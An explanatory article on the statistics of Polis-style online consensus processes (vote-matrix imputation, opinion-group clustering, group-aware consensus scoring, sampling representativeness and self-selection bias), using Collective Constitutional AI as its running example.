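# Sampling, representativeness and sparse votes in online consensus processes

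## How an online consensus process works

An online consensus process is a public consultation in which many people vote on short statements about the same question, and software then searches the votes for statements that people with differing views support. Polis, an open-source web application from 2012, is widely used for this, and several other platforms copy its method. Civic technologists in Taiwan used it in 2015 to consult taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers on how the state should regulate Uber. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, used it to let members of the American public propose rules for a chatbot.

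*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' own account of the method, classes the tool as a wiki survey. The term comes from Salganik and Levy (2015), who gave such a survey three properties. It is greedy, because each person may give as many answers as they like, from one to several hundred; collaborative, because participants write much of the questionnaire; and adaptive, because earlier answers influence which question a person sees next. An opinion poll has none of these properties. It puts a fixed list of questions to everyone, so nearly every respondent answers nearly every question. In a wiki survey, the list grows while people are answering it, and most participants never see most of it.

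### Statements and votes

The organiser of a Polis conversation starts with a short prompt and a set of seed statements, which give the first participants something to vote on and examples of usable statements. Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass, but they cannot reply to it. Anyone who finds a view missing can write a new statement of at most 140 characters, which the platform shows to other participants.

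New statements pass through moderation. Under the strict setting, a statement stays hidden until the organiser accepts it. Under the permissive setting, it appears at once, but the organiser can remove it later, and the votes already cast on it then drop out of the analysis. The author never learns what the organiser decided. The platform also records an automatic "agree" from the author on their own statement, which may not always reflect their view. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, estimated each author's view from their votes on similar statements and predicted disagreement in 18.5% of the cases where an estimate was possible. There were no real votes to check this prediction against. People may sometimes post a view to see how others react to it.

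Polis chooses the next statement to show a participant by weighted random selection. A statement is more likely to be chosen if it is new, if many people agree with it, if few people pass on it, or if it helps to tell participants apart. Some statements therefore collect many more votes than others.

### From votes to opinion groups

The votes go into a vote matrix, with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. Polis codes an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. A cell stays empty if the participant never voted on the statement. Most cells stay empty, and the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says in *Sparse Matrix* that its algorithms must be able to handle this.

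Those algorithms need a number in every cell, so Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes that the statement received. If six people agreed with a statement, three disagreed and one passed, the average is (6 − 3) / 10 = 0.3, and Polis enters 0.3 for everyone who did not vote on it.

Polis next applies principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising a table with many columns. Each participant is a point in a space with one axis for every statement. The method finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most. Polis keeps only these two directions, which gives a flat map on which people who voted alike are close together. In the Uber conversation, the first direction ran from supporters of Uber to opponents and accounted for 22% of the variation in the votes. The second, which seemed to follow attitudes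 to regulation, accounted for 6.2%. The map therefore left out more than 70% of the variation, and the grouping step uses only the map.

The analysis begins by subtracting each column's average, which turns every filled cell into zero, so a person with few real votes lands near the centre of the map whatever they think. Polis corrects for this in two ways. It multiplies each person's position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. With 100 statements, someone who voted on 25 ends up twice as far from the centre, and someone who voted on all of them does not move. Polis also leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.

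Small and colleagues call the seven-vote minimum somewhat arbitrary and say they tuned it by experience. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* describes it as a "magic number", frequently seven and sometimes stricter. Gelauff notes that the software also admits people who had at some point voted on every statement open to them, and makes an exception for very small conversations. The rule can exclude many participants. Close to 2,000 people took part in the Uber conversation, and 1,238 remained after moderation and the seven-vote minimum.

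Polis then divides the map into opinion groups using an algorithm called k-means. It starts with K centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. To save computing time, Polis first forms up to 100 small clusters and then groups those. K-means requires the number of groups, K, to be set in advance, so Polis tries each value from two to five and compares the results by their silhouette scores.

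A point's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the other points in its own group and b is its average distance from the points in the nearest other group. A point at an average distance of 1 from its own group and 3 from the nearest other group scores (3 − 1) / 3, or about 0.67, while a point midway between two groups scores about zero. Polis chooses the K with the highest overall score, but it switches to a new K only after that K has scored highest four times in a row, which keeps the display from flickering.

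The search begins at two groups, so it cannot find that the participants form a single body of opinion. A report of two groups is therefore weak evidence of a divided public. The developers, the Computational Democracy Project, describe k-means in *Opinion Groups* as old, simple and limited in the patterns it can find, and say that there is no one "right way" to detect groups. Each update also starts from the previous one, so the groups in the final report depend partly on the order in which votes arrived.

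### Group-aware consensus

Once the groups exist, Polis can rank statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), also called group-informed consensus. It first estimates, for each group, the probability that a member agrees with the statement:

P = (1 + number of agree votes) / (2 + number of votes)

The denominator is the number of votes the group's members cast on the statement, including passes, so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. GAC is the product of these estimates over all groups.

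Suppose a hypothetical statement receives 100 votes, 84 of them in agreement. Group A cast 80 of the votes and agreed 76 times, which gives P = 77/82 = 0.939. Group B cast 20 and agreed 8 times, so P = 9/22 = 0.409. The GAC is 0.939 × 0.409 = 0.38. If the 84 agreements were instead spread evenly, with 67 of 80 in Group A and 17 of 20 in Group B, the estimates would be 68/82 = 0.829 and 18/22 = 0.818, and the GAC would rise to 0.68. Overall agreement is 84% in both cases. Small and colleagues chose the product so that a large group cannot give a statement a high score over the objections of a small one.

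The added 1 and 2 smooth the agreement rate, which matters most when votes are few. If only one person in a group has voted, and that person agreed, the group's agreement rate is 2/3 rather than 100%. Three agreements out of three give 4/5, and thirty out of thirty give 31/32. A group with no votes has a rate of 1/2, so with two groups, a statement that nobody has voted on starts with a GAC of 0.25.

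The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85% agreement in every group has a GAC of about 0.72 with two groups and about 0.61 with three, so GAC values from conversations with different numbers of groups are not on the same scale.

### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project used as the running example below. Anthropic trains its models partly by Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges candidate responses against a written list of principles, the constitution. Anthropic's staff had put together the existing constitution. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project set out to obtain another from the public and train a model on it.

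A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. They voted in a modified version of Polis. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, participants could submit a statement only after voting on 30 others, or on all those available if there were fewer. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of which they drew directly from principles in the existing constitution. One read "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". In pilots without seed statements, participants were confused and proposed statements outside the scope of the exercise.

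Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds materially changed the outcome, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them, but this conclusion may be too hasty. Small and colleagues say that one limitation of Polis is that statements entered early collect more than their share of votes, and seeds are entered first. The seeds were also meant to show voters what a proper answer looked like, and they did so for everyone who saw them.

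Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated them, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand, and removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible. It reworded some statements instead of removing them. For example, it expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about what the AI should never do to users. After moderation, 275 statements remained, about a quarter of those submitted. By comparison, organisers in Gelauff's conversations rejected about 45% of participants' statements.

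The participants cast 38,252 votes. Both the paper and the developer's earlier announcement, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes divided by 1,002 participants is about 38. Neither publication explains the difference. Somebody may have mistakenly divided by the 1,127 statements, which gives 33.9, or by the number of participants before Anthropic removed invalid ones from the raw data, which would give 34 if that number was about 1,125.

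Polis's standard procedure found two opinion groups. GAC ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 across the statements, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The researchers based their cut-off on the length of the existing constitution, in which two people counted 95 distinct ideas. They broke the public's statements into ideas in the same way and took them in descending order of GAC until they had 95. The last statement included had a GAC of 0.723. The researchers merged statements with nearly the same meaning and rewrote the results as instructions to a model ("Choose the response that…").

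Huang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.723 to produce a document close in length to Anthropic's own constitution, on which they knew the training would work. They acknowledge that they had no true reference point for a threshold. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 60 ideas, the threshold would have been higher, so 0.723 is not a judgment about how much agreement amounts to consensus.

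With two groups, a statement reaches the cut-off of 0.723 if about 85% of each group agrees (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225), or if 95% of one group and 76% of the other agree. Smoothing makes the cut-off hard to reach with very few votes, but ten people could in principle have been enough, since five agreements out of five in each group give 6/7 × 6/7 = 0.73. The median of 0.70 is just below the cut-off, which suggests that many statements narrowly missed being included in the constitution.

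### How large the conversations are, and what is missing from them

Gelauff's study, a preprint of August 2026, gives the best available picture of the usual scale. Nobody keeps an index of Polis conversations, so Gelauff, a research scientist who also works with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, searched the web for public mentions of them and downloaded the data that organisers had left open. The search produced 329 sets of files. Removing duplicates and demonstrations, and recovering one more conversation from a spreadsheet, gave him 271 conversations. He then excluded 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear voting period, two with signs of tampering or similar doubts about the votes, and six others, which left 119.

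| Per conversation | Median | Middle half of conversations | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 332 | 176 to 552 | 33,421 |
| Statements | 128 | 73 to 262 | 7,378 |
| Votes per participant | 32.5 | 25.4 to 51.3 | 131.4 |
| Votes per statement | 78.9 | 51.4 to 120.1 | 3,284.8 |

The largest conversation belonged to Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement that in 2018 asked its early supporters what it should stand for. It raises the average number of participants to 955, so the medians are a better guide to the typical conversation. Even the medians are probably too high, since they leave out the 94 small conversations. The collection is also not a random sample, as a single Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119 conversations.

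Collective Constitutional AI was a large conversation, with three times the median number of participants and almost nine times the median number of submitted statements, but each participant cast a typical number of votes. People seem to spend a few minutes on a Polis conversation and cast about thirty votes, more or less regardless of how many statements there are. Comparing conversations, Gelauff found that 10% more statements went with only about 2% more votes per participant. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would raise each person's votes by about 14%, and the share of the vote matrix that is filled would fall by more than two fifths. These differences between conversations may have other causes, but their direction is unsurprising.

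How many votes are missing depends mostly on the organiser. In 48 conversations that Gelauff calls exhaustible, few new statements got through, and the median participant voted on 93% of those available. In 64 open-ended conversations, the median participant voted on 15%. Both percentages rest on an estimate of which statements were open for voting when each person arrived. Collective Constitutional AI resembles the open-ended kind. Its 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, filling at most 14% of the 275,550 cells in the vote matrix. Participants fill few of the gaps later, since only about one in twelve demonstrably returns for a second session.

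A result drawn from such a matrix can be wrong for two reasons. First, the participants' opinions may differ from those of the organiser's target population, such as US adults. This can happen because the participants are people who chose to take part or whom a recruiter could reach, or by chance in the draw. Second, some votes are missing, so each statement's score is based only on the participants who voted on it. They may differ from the other participants or be too few to give a reliable score.

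Correcting one error can leave the other unchanged. If all 1,002 participants had voted on all 275 statements, they would have been no more typical of the country. Even with a perfect random sample of American adults, six in every seven cells of the vote matrix would still have been empty. The errors can also compound each other. A participant who leaves after six votes belongs to no opinion group and so has no influence on any statement's GAC. If people who leave early hold different views from people who stay, the missing votes change whom the result represents.

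## What it means for participants to be representative

Huang and colleagues describe their 1,002 participants as a representative sample of US adults. The word "representative" has several meanings, and a sample can satisfy one of them while failing another. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller examined how writers used the term in four papers published in 1979 and 1980. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) summarises their findings. Some writers meant that the sample was a miniature of the population, that nothing had favoured the selection of one kind of person over another, that the sample covered the population's variety, or that it consisted of typical cases. Others used the word as shorthand for a sampling method they described later, or to recommend their data without giving any justification.

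### Representative of whom

A sample is representative only in relation to a particular target population. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call the choice of that population crucial but not obvious. Organisers often want to hear from the people a decision affects, or from "stakeholders", but people disagree about who counts as a stakeholder. The same participants can also be representative of one population but not another. For example, the people who answered Aufstehen's consultation might have represented the movement's early supporters, but hardly German voters.

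Huang and colleagues argue that organisers must say which public they mean, so that nobody assumes the result is universal. They chose US adults, rather than Claude's users or everyone it affects. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without the screen had produced poor data. They assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans in a March 2023 Pew survey had heard of ChatGPT or used it.

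If 58% of adults would have passed the screen, the other 42% had no chance of taking part. Suppose that 85% of the adults who would pass agree with a statement, but only 60% of the rest do. Agreement among all adults is then 0.58 × 0.85 + 0.42 × 0.60 = 74.5%. Even a perfect sample of those who pass would overstate it by more than ten points. The excluded share may have been smaller by the time of the vote, because more people had heard of generative AI. Still, the participants could at best represent US adults who already knew something about it.

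### Four meanings

A sample has a **demographic match** with the target population if it contains the same proportions of people with the traits chosen for comparison. Chasalow and Levy distinguish between choosing a trait because it may correlate with the opinions in question and choosing it because it may matter socially or politically. Race could be chosen for either reason, but Huang and colleagues could not match their sample on it because the survey company's tools did not track it.

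A sample can match a population on each trait separately without matching it on combinations of traits. If half of a population is male and half is young, a sample of equal numbers of young men and old women matches it on both traits but contains no young women. Matching every combination becomes impractical as the number of traits grows. Two genders, six age bands, five income bands and four regions make 240 combinations, so a sample of 1,002 would average about four participants for each.

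Matching participants to a population's demographics helps an organiser learn the population's opinions only to the extent that those demographic traits correlate with opinions. Chasalow and Levy repeat an old teaching example in which one estimates the average length of people's right arms by selecting people whose left arms are close to the average. The estimate would be fairly accurate. Age and income presumably predict opinions about chatbots much less accurately than the length of one arm predicts the length of the other.

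A sample has an **opinion match** if each view is as common among the participants as it is in the target population. This is usually what readers of the results care about. The organiser cannot check it directly, because the population's opinions are what the process is meant to find out. The organiser can partly check it by including some questions that a good survey has already put to the population. In deliberative polling, a sample of citizens discusses an issue before answering questions on it. James Fishkin, who invented the method, wants the sample to match the population in both demographics and attitudes. But a match on one statement does not guarantee a match on another, and a Polis conversation may have hundreds of statements.

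**Equal chance** is a property of the selection procedure, which gives everyone in the target population the same chance of being selected. In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to methods instead of samples. By his definition, which Zhao (2020) quotes in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, a method is representative if it lets the statistician attach a confidence interval to every possible sample, and these intervals miss the true value no more often than a rate set in advance, whatever the population is like. The chances don't have to be equal, as long as the statistician knows them and can correct for them.

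A fair procedure can still produce an unrepresentative sample. If 5% of the population holds a view, a lottery that selects 50 people has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of selecting nobody who holds it. Zhao gives the example of the US National Comorbidity Survey, which came as close to random sampling as was feasible. Its core sample was 47.5% male, compared with 49.1% of the population, and the researchers reweighted the answers.

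Since survey sampling began, there has been a tension between how a sample is chosen and how well it matches the population. Statistics Canada's *The First Controversy* recounts that Anders Kiær, a Norwegian statistician, told the International Statistical Institute in 1895 that a carefully chosen part of a population could reflect the whole in miniature. Zhao points out that Kiær wanted both a rational procedure and a miniature population, and that the first does not guarantee the second. Zhao prefers to call a sample representative if its composition is balanced on all relevant features, however the researcher obtained it. This standard is more attainable for consensus processes, since few of them select people at random. However, the organiser then has to know which features are relevant, and has no random draw to protect against imbalance on features nobody thought of.

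**Coverage** means that at least one participant holds each significant viewpoint, whatever its share of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare coverage to Noah's Ark and report that Harry Roberts proposed it in 1971 for selecting committees, to guard against the biases of the people appointing them. The organiser has to decide which viewpoints are significant, and cannot learn from the votes alone whether one is missing.

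### Two test cases

Suppose a panel matches the population on every demographic trait the census records but contains only people who care about the topic. In the population, 30% of every demographic group cares, and 80% of those people support a rule, compared with 40% of everyone else. Support for the rule is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 52% in the population but 80% in the panel. Matching on more demographic traits would not help, because the same share of every demographic group cares.

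Now suppose that a crowd consists mostly of young men but includes every viewpoint. In the population, 60% of people belong to camp A, 30% to camp B and 10% to camp C. In the crowd, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. In both groups, 90% of camp A, 80% of camp B and 20% of camp C support a particular statement. Overall support is therefore 80% in the population but only 45% in the crowd. Polling the crowd would underestimate how many people agree with the statement, but it would still show which camps object to it.

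| | Census-matched panel of people who care | Skewed crowd with every view |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic match | Yes | No |
| Opinion match | Only if people who care think like everyone else | Only by luck |
| Equal chance | No | No, if people came by their own choice |
| Coverage | Only if people who do not care hold no distinct view | Yes |

The kind of representativeness an organiser needs depends on what the participants are there to do. Chasalow and Levy describe how American crop reporting began in 1862 with volunteers whose neighbours trusted their judgement. The volunteers estimated the harvest of their whole area, so being unusually well-informed was an advantage. In the 1920s, the government began asking each volunteer only about his own farm. Whether these farms were like other farms now mattered, and the volunteers' exceptional standing became a problem. Participants in a consensus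 process can likewise serve as informants about the views that exist or as examples of the public.

### The argument that coverage is enough

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, contrast two assumptions. Opinion polls rely on what they call the microcosm hypothesis, that a small representative sample can capture the opinion of the whole population. Polis relies on the bridging hypothesis, which counts a statement as representative if people who are otherwise dissimilar endorse it. On the second assumption, it may seem that the sample need not be representative at all:

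1. Group-aware consensus (GAC) gives each opinion group an equal say, whatever its size.
2. A group's share of the participants therefore does not matter.
3. It is therefore enough that each view is present.

The skewed crowd shows the appeal of this argument. If the software finds the three camps, the statement's GAC is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144, ignoring the smoothing for small numbers. The GAC would be the same in a sample that matched the population exactly, even though overall support differs by 35 points between the two.

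In political theory, Mansbridge's *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) separates two functions of a representative body. When the body votes to settle conflicts of interest, each interest should have weight in proportion to its numbers, but when it deliberates, in theory it only needs somebody to contribute each relevant fact or perspective, and one person may be enough. Writing statements in Polis resembles deliberation in this respect. For example, the public's constitution for Claude included a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own constitution did not specifically focus on. A single participant could have put that idea before the others.

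The first premise is close to true as arithmetic, since a given percentage change in any group's agreement rate changes GAC by the same percentage. But it applies only to the groups the software finds, and those depend on the sample. If only one of the public's camps takes part, Polis still forms at least two groups, so it splits that camp over some lesser disagreement. Statements that the whole camp agrees with then score highly as common ground between groups, even if everyone in an absent camp would reject them.

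The relative size of the camps also affects the map. Polis draws it along the directions in which participants' votes vary most. If a share p of participants agrees with a statement and the rest disagree, the variance of the votes is 4p(1 − p). A statement that divides participants in half has a variance of 1, while one that separates 4% from the rest has a variance of about 0.15. Unless a small camp differs from the others on many statements, it therefore has little influence on the map and may not appear as a separate group.

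Suppose there are 1,000 participants, with 480 each in camps A and B and 40 in camp C, and that 90% of A, 90% of B and 10% of C support a statement. If C forms its own group, the statement's GAC is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the software instead places C's members with B, 436 of the 520 people in the combined group agree, or 84%, and GAC is 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.75. This is above the 0.723 that a statement needed to enter the public's constitution. Everyone's opinions are the same in both calculations. If C had made up a third of the participants, the software would have been much more likely to identify it as a separate group and the statement would probably have failed, so the second premise is false.

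The conclusion also fails if the members of a camp who take part are not typical of it. Suppose the software finds two groups, and the smaller one has 5% of the participants. They are the moderates of their camp, and 85% of them agree with a statement that only 60% of the whole camp would agree with. In the larger group, 90% agree. The 25-point error in the small group raises overall agreement by just over one point, but it raises GAC from 0.54 to 0.77. GAC gives the groups equal weight, which protects a minority from being outvoted but also makes the result very sensitive to which members of the minority take part.

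Mansbridge gives four reasons why disadvantaged groups often need representation in proportion to their numbers, even when a body only deliberates. Several members can develop ideas together, give one another the confidence to state minority positions, and spread out across committees. They can also show the disagreements within their group, which she considers the most important reason. This last reason applies to Polis too, because a handful of people cannot show the range of opinion within a large camp on any platform. The reasons about committees and confidence matter less there, since Polis has no committees and its participants do not have to speak up in a meeting.

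A narrower version of the argument still holds. The groups' relative sizes hardly affect the scores if the software has found the right groups and typical members of each have voted, but coverage alone doesn't guarantee either condition.

### When a result may be called the public's

The opposing argument is that attributing a result to the public makes a claim about people who never voted, because very few members of the public took part. Such a claim needs support, either from a selection procedure in which each person's chance of being chosen is known or from good reasons to think that the participants' opinions resemble everyone else's. Without that support, the result describes only the participants' opinions.

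Descriptive representation is the idea that people can represent others by being like them. Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* set the terms of the debate, objected that this idea left no room for leadership or initiative. Her objection matters little when participants only write short statements and vote. Elected politicians can represent people unlike themselves, partly because voters can remove them. Mansbridge says, for example, that a right-handed legislator can vote for left-handers' interests if ignoring them would lose enough votes at the next election. Participants in a Polis conversation aren't elected and can't be voted out, so their likeness to other people is the main reason to treat their votes as representing anyone else's views.

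Being strict about the word "representative" also matters in practice because the word lends authority. George Gallup promoted his early opinion polls as the voice of the common man. Chasalow and Levy cite historical work suggesting that these polls included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes, partly because these groups did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter.

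Defenders of consensus processes can reply that the aim is to find common ground, not to measure opinion. Revel and Pénigaud similarly want people to treat the results as compasses that suggest a direction, and warn against using them to make binding decisions. One of their examples shows how far common ground can differ from overall support. If 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, and 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another, a bridging method ranks the second higher. So does GAC, which scores the second 0.105 and the first 0.08. Yet if the parties are equal in size, overall support is 45% for the first statement and only 32.5% for the second, which most people in each party do not approve of.

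The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, has not settled whether it is a tool for surveying a population or for developing consensus. The project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* accepts that observers have reasonably raised this question, but does not answer it. It adds that the method is especially open to criticism because participants may see results while they are still voting. This is a defect in a survey, since the results may influence later votes, but some influence may be welcome in a process meant to develop consensus.

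The reply is strong when the claim is only that common ground exists. A few people from each side of the Uber dispute are enough to show that some supporters and some opponents can accept the same rule. Negotiators can then take up the proposal, and a later poll can measure how many others accept it. The claim that most supporters and most opponents accept the rule is about proportions, so it requires typical members of both camps. How much effort an organiser should put into recruitment depends on which claim they want to make. Mansbridge (2023) similarly argues in *Contingent Yes Revisited* that the effort people put into descriptive representation should vary with the need for it.

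Collective Constitutional AI makes a claim about proportions, because the researchers selected statements by GAC. They did not put the finished document to a wider vote before using it. Huang and colleagues call it the "Public" constitution and describe its principles as the choice of a representative sample of the American public. To support that description, they need every view to be present and the participants in each opinion group to vote much as Americans with the same outlook would. Matching participants to the population on age, gender, income and geography cannot establish that they vote this way.

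## Open invitations and self-selection

Many consensus processes recruit by publishing a link. People then take part if they hear about the process and think it worth their time, and both may depend on their opinions. Even a turnout of tens of thousands usually does not make up for this.

### Why a large turnout does not remove the bias

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error of a sample average into three factors:

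error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average among participants minus the average in the population, and f is the share of the population that takes part. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much opinions vary. For a yes-or-no question it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share in favour, so it peaks at 0.5 when the population is evenly split. The last factor, ρ, is the correlation between taking part and being in favour, calculated over the whole population. It is positive if supporters are more likely to join than opponents. Random selection keeps it close to zero. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, however it was selected, provided the recorded answers are true.

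Suppose 33,000 people join from a population of 50 million that is evenly split on a statement, and the correlation ρ between joining and agreeing is only 0.005. The fraction who join, f, is 0.00066, so √((1 − f)/f) is 38.9 and the error is 0.005 × 38.9 × 0.5 = 0.097. The process would report almost 60% support for a statement that half the population supports. A random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n on such a question, so for estimating support, the sample of 33,000 volunteers is about as accurate as a random sample of 26 people.

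An organiser who treated the 33,000 as a random sample would report a margin of error of about half a percentage point, when the real error is 18 times that. Adding participants narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the bias in the estimate, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

Even a very small correlation between people's opinions and whether they respond can make a large sample much less accurate. In a large online survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng found a correlation of roughly -0.005 between supporting Trump and responding. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

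The correlation also looks misleadingly small, because it cannot be large when so few people take part. In the example, it would be only 0.026 even if every participant were a supporter. Participation rates are easier to judge. At a correlation of 0.005, 79 in every 100,000 supporters join, compared with 53 in every 100,000 opponents. Supporters are then about one and a half times as likely to take part, which would be unremarkable for a contested topic.

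If supporters remain 1.5 times as likely as opponents to join, an evenly split population will show 60% support whether 330, 33,000 or 3 million people take part. A perfect random sample of 1,000 is typically off by 1.6 points. To match that, the open process would need supporters and opponents to join at rates within about 7% of each other.

Meng also derives a "law of large populations", under which, for a fixed correlation, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population size. This is correct, but the correlation need not stay fixed. If supporters are 1.5 times as likely to join in both a town and a whole country, the error is ten points in each, and the correlation is smaller in the country. An organiser therefore needs to know how unevenly the two sides respond to the invitation. Very high turnout limits that unevenness. If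 95% of the members of an evenly split club vote, at least 90% of each side must have voted and the error cannot exceed 2.6 points, but no national consultation comes near that turnout.

Nobody can estimate ρ from the votes alone, because everyone in the vote matrix took part. The value of ρ also differs between statements. In a consultation on transport, cyclists may be far more likely than other people to join, which would distort the result on cycle lanes but perhaps not the one on airport taxes.

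Group-aware consensus (GAC) does not remove the problem, since self-selection can occur within each opinion group. Suppose there are two groups, 80% of the people in each would agree with a statement, and those who agree are 1.5 times as likely to join as those who don't. Agreement among participants is then 86% in each group. Ignoring smoothing, GAC rises from 0.64 to 0.73, enough to pass the 0.723 cut-off used for the public's constitution for Claude.

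### A test against vaccination records

Survey results on vaccination can be checked against health authorities' counts of doses, while results on opinions can rarely be checked against a true value. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

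| Survey | Usual number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Household Pulse's intervals nearly always missed it. In April 2021, the Facebook survey estimated national uptake no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have.

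The organisers of all three surveys chose whom to invite instead of opening them to anyone. Facebook invited a random selection of its active users, and the Census Bureau drew households at random from those for which it had a phone number or email address. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. The Facebook and Census Bureau surveys could still be biased because some people were not on the lists and many others did not answer. People with no more than a high-school education are 39% of American adults, but they made up 19% of Facebook's respondents in late March and 14% of respondents to the Census Bureau's Household Pulse. They were also less likely to have had a vaccine dose. Bradley and colleagues conclude that such imbalances explain only part of the error. An organiser who posts an open link has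 even less control over who answers.

The researchers who designed and ran the Facebook survey disputed an earlier version of this analysis in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but say they built it to detect changes and compare places, not to estimate a national percentage. It did much better at ranking the states by vaccination rate. They calculated that matching its ranking on 27 March 2021 would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people, rising to 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. They also object that the identity does not account for wrong answers. If some respondents misreported their vaccination, the calculation attributes the resulting error to who took part.

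Ranking matters for consensus processes because they mostly use votes to put statements in order. Even if a crowd's measured support is off by ten points, it can still distinguish a statement with 95% support from one with 30%. But the Facebook survey ranked states on the same question, so its bias had some reason to be similar across states. Polis ranks different statements voted on by the same crowd, and self-selection may inflate support for one statement while reducing it for another. Close rankings are therefore much less trustworthy than wide gaps. Even the survey ranked states poorly in March, when their vaccination rates were similar, and improved as the rates moved apart.

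Tests in other countries give similar but less consistent results. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the international version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, was off by 37 points on average between May and September 2021. A survey with a median of 2,700 responses was off by 14. In Germany, von Glasenapp (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, checked 34 academic surveys of people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. Surveys that selected people at random and offered them two ways to answer, such as on paper or online, did best, with an average error of 4 points. Web surveys without random selection varied most. Some were accurate, but an organiser cannot know in advance whether theirs will be. Random selection did not guarantee accuracy either, since the people selected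 could still decline. All the random surveys conducted only by telephone or only online overestimated vaccination in this age group.

### Who joins open conversations

This question cannot be answered from the standard Polis data. According to Gelauff's list, the files that the platform exports contain votes, times, statements and opinion groups, but no field for age, gender or place of residence. An organiser who wants such information can add what Polis calls meta-statements, such as "I currently own a cat", which participants can agree with, disagree with or pass on like any other statement.

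Taiwan's vTaiwan is the best-known series of open consultations. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) reports that it has involved more than 200,000 participants since 2014 and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. The study follows a consultation from December 2024 on how Taiwan should regulate AI. On Polis, 104 people voted, and 44 self-selected participants attended a workshop in Taipei three days after the online count. Some people did both, but each group included people who were not in the other. The organisers collected no demographic data on either group.

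Polis divided the online voters into five opinion groups, averaging about 21 people each. Even a random sample of 104 would have had a margin of error of almost ten points overall, and more than 20 points within a group of that size. Self-selection adds further error. As Meng points out, though, the honestly reported margin of error for a small sample is wide enough to offer some protection against a moderate bias.

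The same study describes a process in Winterthur, Switzerland, where the organisers sent 300 postal invitations to choose citizens who would distribute the city's arts funding. Only 37 people accepted, so self-selection played a large part here too. Unlike at the Taipei workshop, the organisers recorded who came, so readers can see that women were overrepresented and take this into account. Of the 35 people at the final meeting, 22 were women, and ages ran from 20 to 82.

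Aufstehen's consultation of its early supporters shows that recruiting through a political network can produce a large turnout. Gelauff found that its more than 33,000 participants cast 26% of their votes in the first 24 hours, which suggests that many of them were already following the movement. Gelauff gives no demographic breakdown of the participants. The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* cites this conversation as evidence of scale and says that, "with random sampling", such numbers are enough for a population of any size. This is correct, but Aufstehen's participants were not a random sample.

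Activist networks can have a large effect on smaller conversations as well. Suppose 300 people find a consultation through the local press, and half of them agree with a proposal. A campaign group then emails its 10,000 members, and 3% of them join. If 95% of these 300 newcomers agree, overall support rises from 50% to 72.5%, although nobody has changed their mind or broken a rule. GAC limits the effect if the campaigners form an opinion group of their own, but not if they join several groups. In either case, they can also submit many of the statements.

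### The Austrian climate assembly

In 2022, Austria held a national climate assembly, the Klimarat, in which a selected panel of citizens met over six weekends. Five Polis conversations ran alongside it and were open to everyone else. Gelauff reports more than 5,000 participants in these conversations, while *Climate assemblies* reports around 6,000. Anyone interested could rate 100 statements written by the assembly and add their own ideas, and the assembly then discussed the results.

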